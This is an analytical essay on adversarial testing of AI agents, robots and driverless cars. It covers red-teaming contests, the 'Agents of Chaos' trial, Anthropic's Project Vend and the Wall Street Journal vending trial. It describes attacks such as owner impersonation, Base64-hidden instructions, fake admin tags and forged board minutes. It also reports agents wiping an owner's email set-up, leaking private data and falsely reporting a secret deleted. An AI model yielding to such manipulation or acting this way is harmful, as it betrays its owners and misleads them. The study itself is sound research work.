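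The attackers were language models, which are known to react to small changes in wording. A person might fill the gaps in a vague instruction from experience, so the effect on people could be smaller or different. The result for examples is also weaker than it looks, because whether a version had examples depended on which of the five originals it came from, and any other difference between the originals could have caused the gap. The results for kind of harm and level of detail are sounder because the researchers varied both deliberately.

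Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of instructions matters nearly as much as the choice of model. Changing the kind of harm typically altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the model by 1.31. This claim is a little too strong, because asking for a different harm changes the subject of the test as well as its wording. Also, all five models had licences that allowed such attacks, and a more varied group could have differed much more, as the 17-fold spread in the 2026 competition suggests. Their recommendation to publish the instructions with the results is still sensible and takes little effort.

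People who build collections of attacks make similar choices. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design such collections or use them to evaluate models. Their professional backgrounds influenced whether they treated red teaming as open exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. The researchers argue that the practitioners' ideas of risk tended to leave out who was using the model, in what setting, and how a conversation developed.

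The two studies are useful together because simulations can show how much these choices change a success rate, while interviews can show why real organisers make them. Their findings still matter after a contest ends, because both Gray Swan contests produced collections for testing later models. Any harm that the organisers left out in 2025 will also be missing from tests that use the collection on new models.

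### Motives, absentees and simulated stakes

If the organisers had divided the prizes equally among successful attacks, each attack would have earned about $3 in 2025 and $5 in the later contest. A criminal who diverted one company's payment could make thousands of times as much and would have reason to spend weeks studying that company, whereas contest participants do better by moving on to the next scenario. The contests are therefore better evidence of what a skilled person can do quickly across many tasks than of what a patient attacker could do to one victim.

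Some of the most skilled attackers probably stay away, because anyone planning to use or sell a valuable attack would lose it by entering. In the 2026 competition, Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the British and American institutes the full data. A few absentees could matter, since a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Nobody can estimate from either contest what the absentees would have achieved.

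Participants also risked nothing when an attack failed, so contests are a harsher test than ordinary use for a system whose owner watches for abuse and can suspend accounts.

The simulated surroundings may affect the agents as well. In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded in 2.5 per cent of attempts on coding agents, whose scenarios used records of real coding sessions, and in 4.8 per cent on agents with other tools, some of them simulated by a language model. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the realistic records were more like the material in the models' safety training. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed. UK AISI reviewed more than 2,700 records from its own tests and found a few cases in which models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently.

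A more realistic contest would need real accounts, and a successful attack could then hurt somebody. The medical clerk's 100 patients were invented, so participants could spend a month trying to steal their records, which no clinic could responsibly allow with real patients.

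## AI agents left running among invited attackers

Researchers can give an agent real accounts without endangering patients if they own the accounts and fill them with invented secrets. They can also drop the contest's fixed goals and scores and let people interact with the agent however they like for days. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial of this kind. Anthropic tried something simpler in 2025, when it put an agent in charge of a small office shop.

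### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents in the 2026 trial ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, tools and stored notes. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on Discord, a chat service. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second server. Each agent also had an email account and could run commands on its own computer and rewrite its own instruction files. The computers were isolated virtual machines in the cloud, so an agent could wreck its own machine without reaching anybody's personal files.

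Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. In many of the attacks, somebody else asked the agent for something only the owner should get.

After the agents introduced themselves to lab members by email, the organisers invited the whole lab and some outside collaborators to try to break them. Twenty AI researchers took part and chose their own goals. The paper describes eleven cases, though one is mostly about two agents working out how to download a research paper, and another happened after the two weeks ended.

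People started most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw could wake an agent every 30 minutes to look for work, but this feature often failed. The trial is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to people who approach them than of what they do when left alone.

### Three failures

In the first case, a researcher gave Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret, to see whether it would tell its owner. Ash agreed, but then mentioned on a public Discord channel that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete her email.

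Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested several workarounds, including a reset of the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked the researcher to confirm, and when she did, it wiped its own email set-up, which the owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

Ash asked for confirmation before doing something drastic, which is usually a good safeguard. But it asked the person who wanted the reset, not the owner, who would be harmed by it.

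Ash later posted its own version of events on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where an agent from outside the lab put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing a password. The virtual machines isolated the agents' files but did not stop the agents from posting publicly. The posting did no serious damage, unlike what happened in some other tests, where agents reached the systems of outside organisations.

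The second case concerned private data. The researchers gave Jarvis an invented owner and planted his Social Security number, bank account and medical details in ordinary emails. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number. A researcher then posed as a colleague with a deadline and asked for a list of recent emails, followed by their contents. Jarvis sent them with nothing blacked out, including the Social Security number it had refused to give. When he asked it to check for omissions, it produced all 18 conversations from the previous 12 hours, up from six in its first list.

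In the third case, an attacker changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed at first, because a Discord user's ID stays the same when the display name changes. The attacker then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange and accepted him as the owner. It followed his instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. He also changed its name and gave himself administrative access.

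Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. If the trial had ended a few days earlier, the paper might have listed impersonation among the attacks that Ash resisted.

### Two attempts that failed

One researcher tried to make an agent spread a malicious message to other agents. He hid the instructions in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and presented them as an urgent system update. The agent decoded the string and refused. He put similar instructions in a picture of a corkboard, and the agent read them but also refused to follow them. He then typed false settings commands and administrator tags, claimed they had switched off the safety rules, and asked how to start a car without its key. The agent refused more than 14 variations.

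These attacks took more technical skill than asking Jarvis for emails, but they also looked much more like attacks, because fake administrator tags have hardly any innocent use. A colleague with a deadline may well need an email, so it would be hard to train an agent to refuse such requests without making it useless as an assistant.

In the other failed attempt, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira from his own address, claiming to be their owner. He wrote that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts, and asked the agents to stop obeying messages from those accounts. Both refused, and congratulated each other on Discord.

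The two agents were right to refuse, but their reasons were poor. They checked the researcher's story by messaging the owner's Discord account, but a thief in control of that account would have given the same reassuring answer. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further support, though both relied on the same account. They also rejected every other proof the researcher offered, including photographs, so they would also have refused an owner who really had lost his accounts.

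### The model and the software around it

Some of these failures came from OpenClaw or the way the researchers had set it up. Shapira and colleagues call such failures *contingent*, meaning better engineering would probably fix them. They call others *fundamental* because fixing them may require a different design. They accept that many cases contain some of each. With a working delete button, Ash would probably have kept its email, but the button would not have improved how Ash weighed a stranger's secret against its owner's email.

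The paper's main example of a fundamental problem is that a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it cannot tell for certain whether an order came from its owner or from someone else. Another is that the agents didn't keep track of who could read what. Ash promised to reply "silently via email only" while posting on a public channel.

Shapira and colleagues also count the false display name as a fundamental failure, which is only partly convincing. They say the owner could reduce the risk by writing his permanent Discord ID into the agent's instructions. Ordinary software could go further and check the ID before the agent deletes anything, regardless of the display name. Shapira and colleagues are right that checking identity gets harder when an agent works across many services, some of which have no reliable ID.

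Another attack supports their argument better. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could edit the linked page, and he later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to talk other agents into shutting down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed them from the server. An ID check on incoming messages would not have stopped this, because Ash was following a document linked in its own memory and nobody had to impersonate the owner. A rule that only the owner can approve removals would have limited the damage.

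The company that supplies the model can also cause failures. Quinn's answers about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai broke off with an "unknown error". The researchers attribute this to Moonshot's service, so neither the owner nor OpenClaw's developers could have fixed it.

### An office shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which the company and the start-up Andon Labs had an AI agent run a small shop. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claudius could search the web, but its email tool only appeared to reach the outside world. Andon Labs received the messages and played the wholesaler, so the agent could not bother real suppliers.

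Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but staff talked it into numerous discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

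The two phases and the later newsroom trial differed in several ways at once:

| Trial | Model | Control over purchases | Supervising agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Andon Labs acted as wholesaler | None | Lost money |
| Anthropic, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | A person checked each purchase | Seymour Cash | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
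| Newsroom, version one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A journalist approved each purchase | None | Gave everything away |
| Newsroom, version two | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single orders up to $80 without approval | Seymour Cash | Gave everything away again |

For phase two, Anthropic also gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. The company made Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a request, and considered this one of the most useful changes. The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many.

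Staff then made more inventive requests. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, and both agents were ready to proceed until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. Claudius offered another employee a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the supervising agent, staff convinced Claudius that a man called Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the organisers had to step in.

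### The newsroom trial

Anthropic's staff eventually grew bored of attacking the shop, so in November 2025 the company offered it to the Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern, the Journal columnist who looked after the machine, reported the result in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). Claudius started with $1,000.

The first version of Claudius was strict when only a few journalists were in the chat. It said it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and explained why it couldn't sell cigarettes. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, sent more than 140 messages and persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, invented a company rule that required Claudius to stop charging, and every price went to zero.

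Claudius also bought a PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt. The article's headline gives the loss as "hundreds of dollars", perhaps because the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

The second version arrived after a week and at first refused special requests. Long then produced a document stating that the shop's legal purpose was to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the staff, along with fake board minutes suspending Seymour's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour that the minutes looked fabricated, and Seymour demanded confirmation from a real board member. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the minutes anyway, and everything was free again.

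Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as the conversations filled its *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. This is plausible but doesn't explain the result well, because Claudius had recognised the forgery. The agents had no rule requiring a named person to confirm a document before it could suspend their instructions. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, also told Stern that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones Anthropic's customers use.

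In the first version, Stern had to approve each purchase, so she presumably let the PlayStation and the fish through. A manager with her own money at stake would have refused them, and the debt would have been smaller. The safeguard failed because Stern was also writing an article about what would happen. Still, the low budget made this a safe way to let dozens of people attack a working business.

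### Shops open to the public

In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. It gave an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco, a corporate credit card and $100,000, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna hired two people without telling them at the start of their interviews that their manager would be an AI. It then forgot to schedule anyone for opening day but found somebody at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). In September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

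A second agent, Mona, has used Google's Gemini to run a café in Stockholm since April. By May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the spending was on setting up. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) lists orders for 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Mona also messaged the baristas outside working hours.

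Most visitors to these shops want to buy something, so the trials are more realistic than the newsroom's but less adversarial. They can also harm more people. A journalist who gets a free fish loses nothing, but a shop employee depends on being paid, so Andon Labs employs Luna's staff itself and guarantees their wages.

### Why these trials give no failure rates

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures were possible, not to measure how common they are. They did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

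Even with complete records, researchers would have to decide what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. Long's Soviet vending machine exchange has a success rate of 100 per cent if it counts as one attempt, but less than 1 per cent if each of its more than 140 messages counts separately. The researcher who asked Ash to keep a secret found something other than what they were testing for, so it is unclear whether that test counts as a success. Contests can report success rates because their organisers settle both questions in advance.

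Better records would still help in estimating how often attacks succeed. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) notes that people at the host companies usually try to fool each Andon Labs agent several times a day. Andon Labs already uses another model to check the agents' histories for signs of misbehaviour. That model could also list apparent attacks, successful or not, which would give at least a rough count of attempts.

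The trials also lack a control group, so the 2026 paper offers only weak evidence that Claude was safer than Kimi K2.5. Eight of the eleven cases involve only agents that used Kimi, but four of the six agents used Kimi, and the Kimi and Claude agents had different servers, owners and visitors.

Phase two of Project Vend has a similar weakness. Anthropic changed the model, instructions, tools and management, but admits that staff had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, so some of the shop's improvement may have come from its customers. The newsroom trial had the opposite bias, because the journalists who faced the second version had already practised on the first.

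The attackers also knew they were taking part in a study. They could try things that would get an employee sacked, which probably made them bolder than ordinary customers, but they had little reason to be discreet. A real thief would rather take one free item a week than persuade the shop to announce in front of 70 people that everything was free. The newsroom trial is good evidence that people can persuade such an agent to abandon its prices, but weak evidence about how long a quiet fraud would last.

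### What a preset list would have missed

A contest organiser could have listed some of these failures in advance. Jarvis's disclosure closely resembles the medical-clerk scenario in the 2025 contest, and any test of a shop agent would check whether it sells below cost. Shapira and colleagues also found that failures they saw matched five of the ten categories in a well-known list of security risks from OWASP, a software security foundation.

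But a category such as "excessive agency" doesn't tell a tester what to look for. Suppose a contest had counted an attack on Ash as successful only if Ash revealed the password to its owner. Ash never did, so an automatic judge would have recorded a successful defence even though the owner's email set-up was wrecked. Doug and Mira would also have passed a test of whether they obeyed the false owner, and nobody would have learned how poor their checks were.

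A preset measure can also miss a failure that changes form. If Anthropic had scored phase two by the number of discounts, Seymour Cash would have looked like a great success, because the score would have left out the refunds and store credits.

Testing the newsroom agent with a single exchange would have given a misleading result. A tester who asked for a PlayStation on the first day would have received a firm refusal and recorded a pass. The journalists got one because they could return in greater numbers and with new stories. In the 2026 contest on indirect prompt injection, the agent had only one turn, so participants could not gradually overcome its resistance in this way.

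Some failures happened without an attacker. Over one night in the spring of 2025, Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and claimed it had visited the Simpsons' home address to sign a contract. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It stopped only after inventing a meeting where somebody explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. A tester could now add "claims to be human" to a list of target behaviours, but would struggle to write a scenario for it because Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

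## Robots and driverless cars among people nobody recruited

The journalists who talked Claudius into buying a PlayStation were invited to try. Robots and driverless cars that work in public also meet people who never agreed to take part in a test and who have their own reasons for getting in the way. These encounters are as realistic as a test can be, because they are what other tests try to imitate. But nobody sets the rules, counts the attempts or decides when the attacker has to stop.

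### Children and a robot in a shopping centre

Dražen Brščić and colleagues sent a remotely operated robot called Robovie 2 to patrol a shopping centre in Osaka. If somebody blocked its path, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it turned and went the other way. Some children blocked it on purpose, and some went on to punch, kick or shake it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*. One child called it an idiot eight times. On a couple of occasions, a child hit it on the head with a bottle.

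Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 of the children who had abused the robot, aged five to nine. Most had done it out of curiosity about how it would react, or for fun. Seventeen described the robot as human-like and three as machine-like, and about half thought that it found their behaviour stressful or painful. People evidently don't always sympathise with a human-like robot, but the researchers interviewed only children who had misbehaved, so the answers don't show whether a more machine-like robot would have been abused less.

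The children also influenced one another. *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* (Yamada, Kanda and Tomita, 2023) divides the behaviour into four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. In 12 hours of recordings, during which 522 children visited the area, a child was more likely to approach the robot when other children were there, and more likely to start mild or physical abuse when another child was already doing it. In 40 hours of recordings, 363 children physically abused the robot, and abuse tended to get worse when others joined in or encouraged it.

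These are correlations, and bold children may just have bold friends, but they are a good reason not to treat attempts by a crowd as independent. If one child's kick makes the next child's more likely, a robot that copes with single children in a laboratory may do much worse in a crowd.

The same child could both abuse a robot and help it. In Yamada, Kanda and Tomita's *Qualitative Research of Robot-Helping Behaviors in a Field Trial*, the robot handed out leaflets and sometimes dropped one. The researchers found 47 such cases in about 72 hours of video. In one of them, a child who had earlier abused the robot came to its aid, which a paid attacker would have no reason to do.

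### Running away and getting angry

Brščić and colleagues responded by programming the robot to move away before children abused it. The abuse happened mostly when children were in groups with no adult nearby. The researchers built a statistical model of it and combined this with a simulation of pedestrians. The robot estimated its risk of abuse from how long an interaction had lasted, how many people were around, and whether they were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. If the risk was high, it headed for a taller person or a busier part of the building.

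Abuse became less common when the researchers had the robot escape to a parent in the real shopping centre. But Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) point out in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that a robot that is running away is not doing its job. A child who wants to stop the patrol succeeds once the robot goes to stand beside a parent. The four-legged robot that stayed safe by never getting in its opponent's way had the same weakness.

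The height rule also assumes that adults will protect the robot, but running towards the nearest tall person would not have saved HitchBOT. The Canadian hitchhiking robot travelled thousands of miles with the help of strangers until vandals, apparently adults, destroyed it in 2015 and left it at the roadside, according to Business Insider's *Japanese researchers watch as a gang of children beats up their robot*.

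Nishiwaki and colleagues tried making the robot act angry instead. They programmed Robovie-II to respond to obstruction by staying calm, becoming furious, showing quiet anger or scolding. Its anger score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by two points for every second somebody blocked it and fell by half a point for every second nobody did. Mild anger began at 65 and strong anger at 95, so if the score started at zero, a child had to block the robot for about 33 seconds to trigger mild anger and about 48 seconds to trigger strong anger.

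Twenty-three children aged seven to nine spent six minutes with each version of the robot, which had its own hat and name tag. They blocked the calm robot an average of 4.65 times and the furious one 2.91 times, a fall of 37 per cent. Quiet anger and scolding made no clear difference. The total time that children spent blocking the robot did not fall significantly in any version, and that time matters more for finishing a patrol than the number of interruptions.

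To make this comparison, the researchers gave up some of the realism of the shopping centre. A student assistant stood in front of the robot to show each child how it reacted, asked the child to try, and gave encouragement later if the child lost interest. The children therefore had an adult's permission to misbehave, which the children in Osaka did not have. The assistant also withdrew to a corner, so the experiment lacked the crowd that made the abuse worse in public.

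Even so, the children did things the programmers had not planned for. Many walked directly behind or beside the robot, which never reacted to them because it counted only a person standing in front as an obstruction. One child lay down in its path and pretended to sleep.

### The crosswalk game

A driverless car can't run away from pedestrians, and its makers can't let it threaten them. In 2016, before any company ran a large driverless taxi service, the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball argued that people would take advantage of these limits. His paper, *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018), treats a crossing without traffic lights as a game of chicken, in which each side is better off going first but a collision is the worst result for both.

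The following payoffs are illustrative. The pedestrian's comes first in each pair and the car's second:

| | Car stops | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −1 | −1,000, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

Either side loses one point by waiting. In a collision, the pedestrian loses 1,000 points and the car loses 100, which represents repairs, lawsuits and lost business. The game has two stable outcomes, in which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car stops, or the pedestrian waits and the car drives on.

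Which of these happens depends on what the pedestrian expects. Let *s* be the chance that the car fails to stop. She loses 1,000*s* points on average if she crosses and 1 point if she waits, so she should cross only if *s* is below one in 1,000. If one human driver in 100 is too drunk, distracted or angry to stop, she would lose ten points on average by crossing, so she waits. If a driverless car always stops, she crosses every time, and the car loses a point at every meeting, however well it drives.

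Millard-Ball's pedestrian can be confident because a driverless car "will not be drunk or distracted", as he put it in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*. Makers have little choice but to build cars that yield. Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their cars, according to *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* in Maclean's, which gave them a strong reason to avoid hitting anyone. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, every maker had to treat the danger as real.

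In principle, a manufacturer could make the pedestrian doubt again that the car will stop. With the payoffs above, a car that drove on at random once in 500 crossings would make her wait, because crossing would lose her two points on average. It would also kill people who stepped out by mistake, so no responsible company would build it. A fine could deter deliberate obstruction without hurting anyone. If the fine were 50 points and the police caught one offender in 20, blocking a car would lose the offender 2.5 points on average, more than the one point gained.

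Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, thought the likely result was gridlock. He imagined Manhattan, San Francisco and even central Phoenix jammed with driverless cars by 2050. But he also saw a benefit, as he expected the cars to encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking, according to UC Santa Cruz. A pedestrian who has the right of way and crosses confidently is hardly an attacker, even if the car's owner loses time.

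*Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, in The Drive, points out that the argument assumes a pedestrian will recognise the car as driverless, trust its sensors, and trust the human driver in the next lane. Maclean's describes the full effect on a road with only driverless cars, but no large city has such a road yet. When Millard-Ball spoke to his university, he had not tried stepping in front of a driverless car. He said he wanted to, but always noticed them "a bit too late".

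### Cones, fists and eggs

In 2023, protesters in San Francisco exploited the caution of driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which immobilised each car until somebody removed the cone. In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, people set fire to several driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Some people now deliberately block driverless cars because they know the software won't move towards a person standing close by, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched a Waymo's windows for six minutes and screamed at the three people inside for "giving money to a robot". A crowd gathered, and some of them apparently cheered him on, much like the children in Osaka.

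One of the passengers, Doug Fulop, said Waymo's support staff told them to stay in the car. Nobody could override the software, and the company did not take control remotely. The car drove off only when the man got distracted and stepped far enough away. The police arrived later. Fulop has stopped using Waymo at night.

More reports followed in the summer. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) described another passenger left helpless while somebody vandalised the car. *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* (International Business Times) reported that a man in East Hollywood climbed onto a Waymo in the middle of an intersection and tore out parts while traffic stood still. Police pulled him off and arrested him.

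In the newest case, Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Denver police suspect one man of throwing eggs at Waymo cars at least 30 times after the service opened there in September 2026. The police were not sure they could charge him with a crime, and a fine can't deter people if the police can't impose it.

These incidents confirm part of Millard-Ball's argument, that anyone on foot can hold up a car that always stops for people. But the pedestrian in his crosswalk game wants to save a few seconds and then walk away, whereas the man in San Francisco wanted to stop the car and frighten the people in it. He benefited from the delay, so he kept the car there for six minutes. The game also has only two players, which leaves out the passengers, who had the most to fear.

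There is much less evidence for the gridlock he predicted. Barmann reports that Waymo cars made San Francisco's traffic worse on 4 July 2026, and that Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted the state about it. But driverless cars can block a street without anyone exploiting them, so a traffic jam alone doesn't confirm the theory. A fair test would compare how often pedestrians step out in front of driverless cars and ordinary ones at the same crossings.

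### What Waymo has changed

Waymo's cars now drive somewhat more assertively than when they first appeared in San Francisco, though SFist says they remain very cautious when pedestrians are near a crosswalk. Driving more assertively may reduce the advantage of someone who only wants to go first. It does little against someone who stands in front of the car and refuses to move, because the car would have to push him or risk hitting him while driving around him.

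The company also reviews footage from its cars and sometimes reports what it finds to the police. International Business Times describes a case in which Waymo contacted the police about underage drinking and the use of toy gel guns in one of its cars, and officers detained two 15-year-olds. Recording can deter people who would mind being identified, but it did not help Fulop during his six minutes.

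Some passengers prefer a driverless car even when people attack it. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology writer, was in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five people on e-bikes surrounded it, banged on its windows and tried to open the doors. He told The New York Times that he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and pressed him to hand over his wallet or phone. The car's outside cameras also reassured him.

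Fulop and Sorman-Nilsson don't necessarily disagree about the software. A locked car that stays still is good protection against people who want a wallet and will leave if they can't get it. It is poor protection against someone trying to break the windows, and terrible against someone with petrol. An operator watching through the cameras could tell these cases apart better than a fixed rule could, and might find a safe way out. That would require the company to let staff move the car remotely, which creates a new target for hackers.

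### Weapons tested in Ukraine

An enemy army has a strong motive to defeat the machines used against it. It can jam a drone's radio link or shoot the drone down, study the wreckage and change its methods before the next one arrives. In July 2025, Ukraine began offering foreign arms makers the chance to test their products in these conditions through "Test in Ukraine", a scheme run by Brave1, a state-backed group that invests in and buys defence technology.

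In the simplest version, a company ships its product to Ukraine, trains soldiers online to use it and waits for their report, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025). A company can also take part on site and adjust the product during the trials, or leave the whole evaluation to Brave1, according to The Defense Post's *Ukraine Invites Foreign Defense Tech Firms to Test Weapons on Battlefield*. The maker gets a detailed performance report with suggested changes, while Ukraine gets an early look at new weapons.

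Forty-five foreign companies had applied to the scheme by mid-August 2025, according to DSEI's *‘Test in Ukraine’ initiative attracts 45 international companies* (2025). The Ukrainian government's portal Digital State names Diehl, a German manufacturer, as the first participant. *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026) reports that the number of applicants had reached the hundreds by May 2026. Application numbers measure demand for the tests rather than how well the weapons performed, and neither Brave1 nor the makers appear to have published results for a named system.

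The early headlines about the front line also need qualifying, because some of the testing happens at proving grounds. *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* reports that companies with a permit have their products evaluated at a proving ground in "near-combat conditions". Soldiers with battlefield experience then recommend changes, and only some companies receive data from front-line use. The options listed in Scroll.media's *Test in Ukraine* also include testing grounds that closely simulate combat.

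Soldiers at a proving ground can copy the Russian jamming they last met and repeat a trial after changing one setting, but a Russian unit at the front can use a new kind of jamming that nobody in Ukraine has seen. For many of the companies, the test may therefore be a well-informed imitation of the enemy, closer to training against the opposing force at Fort Irwin than to war.

It is also unclear how much the machines decide for themselves. Euronews' *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine* (2025) lists drones, loitering munitions (which circle an area before diving onto a target), naval drones, electronic warfare systems and "AI-driven products". Those categories cover both a drone that a soldier steers by video throughout its flight and one that recognises and follows a target after losing contact with its operator. A crash under jamming is a radio failure in the first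 kind, but may be caused by a bad decision by the software in the second. A report on robustness should say which decisions the machine was making when it failed.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists the scheme as a source of AI risk in its incident monitor. The entry, *Ukraine Launches Platform for Foreign AI-Enabled Weapons Testing in Active War Zone* (2025), said that nobody had reported any harm by then. It is weak evidence about whether the scheme causes harm, because an AI wrote the summary when the scheme had only just started, and harm caused by a prototype would be hard to separate from the other harm in a war.

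### Incidents without a denominator

As with the newsroom's shop, there is no public count of attempts. The closest substitute is Waymo's mileage, which Stumpf puts at more than 270 million miles without a human driver, rising by about 4 million a week. But nobody was trying to stop the car during most of those miles, so the total doesn't measure how well it copes when someone tries.

The number of reported incidents is no better a guide. Thirty eggings in Denver may all be the work of one adversary. If he moves away, the city's rate could fall to nearly zero even though neither the cars nor the public's attitude to them has changed. Counting hostile people as well as hostile acts would avoid this mistake, but somebody would have to identify those people.

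News reports distort the picture further. Suppose people block driverless cars 1,000 times in a year, and in 990 cases the car gets away within ten seconds. Newspapers will probably hear about some of the other ten, and a person who reads only those stories would conclude that a blocked car always gets stuck. But newspapers will also miss the pedestrian who steps out and saves three seconds, the behaviour that Millard-Ball's theory is mainly about. Because the errors run in both directions, assuming that things are better than they look won't correct for them.

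Video has the same problem and can mislead in other ways. After hitchBOT was destroyed, CBC reported doubts about surveillance footage that supposedly showed the attack (cited in Yamada et al.). Even a genuine clip usually starts after someone notices trouble and takes out a phone. By then, the car may have been trying to leave for a minute.

Researchers can do better by recording what everyone does. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a small humanoid robot or a person offered free gifts to passers-by, who did not know they were in a study. Several people stole from the robot or handled it aggressively, but 388 ignored it, compared with 17 who ignored the person. A video of only the thefts would have made the public look hostile, even though the most common response the researchers describe was indifference.

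Waymo could probably produce similar figures from its recordings. It could report how many times a person deliberately held up a car for more than a minute, how long each case lasted, whether passengers were inside, and how it ended. Outsiders now depend on passengers' accounts and whatever the company chooses to release. The arms makers in Ukraine have even less reason to publish, since an honest report of a weapon's weaknesses would help the enemy as well as customers judging whether the weapon is worth its price.

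### When deployment becomes a test on the public

A company is testing a machine on the public when it can foresee an attack, doesn't know how the machine will cope, and relies on encounters with strangers to find out. The strangers have the full freedom of a live adversary, but the test has none of the safeguards that the Marines or the F-16 pilots had. Learning from use does not by itself turn the public into test subjects. Every company learns from its customers, and a carmaker that ignored what happened to its cars would be negligent.

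By that standard, the first cone on a bonnet was probably an ordinary surprise, because few engineers would have thought of it. The failure to prepare for the attack on Fulop's car is harder to excuse, because by January 2026 people had been obstructing driverless cars for years and had burned several. A company could have hired somebody to block a car and hammer on its windows in a closed yard, with staff in the back seat, and measured how long the car took to get away. The test would have been less realistic than an attack by an enraged stranger at night, but it would still have shown that the passengers had no way out.

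If the figures show that driverless taxis prevent more injuries than they cause, that is a fair argument for deploying them before they can handle every attacker, since waiting would lead to more deaths. It does not excuse skipping the cheap test in the yard. The argument also concerns the total number of injuries, while the risk of an attack falls on particular people, including some who, unlike passengers, did not choose to be involved, such as the drivers stuck behind the car in East Hollywood.

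Ukraine's case for early use is stronger, because soldiers who wait for a finished weapon may have to fight with a worse one. They also know they are in danger and can report what went wrong. But a soldier under orders is less free to refuse a prototype than a laboratory volunteer, and civilians near the front cannot refuse at all. Before using a machine that can choose a target, the army should find out at the proving ground what it does when jamming cuts its link to the operator.

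## Software attackers in place of people

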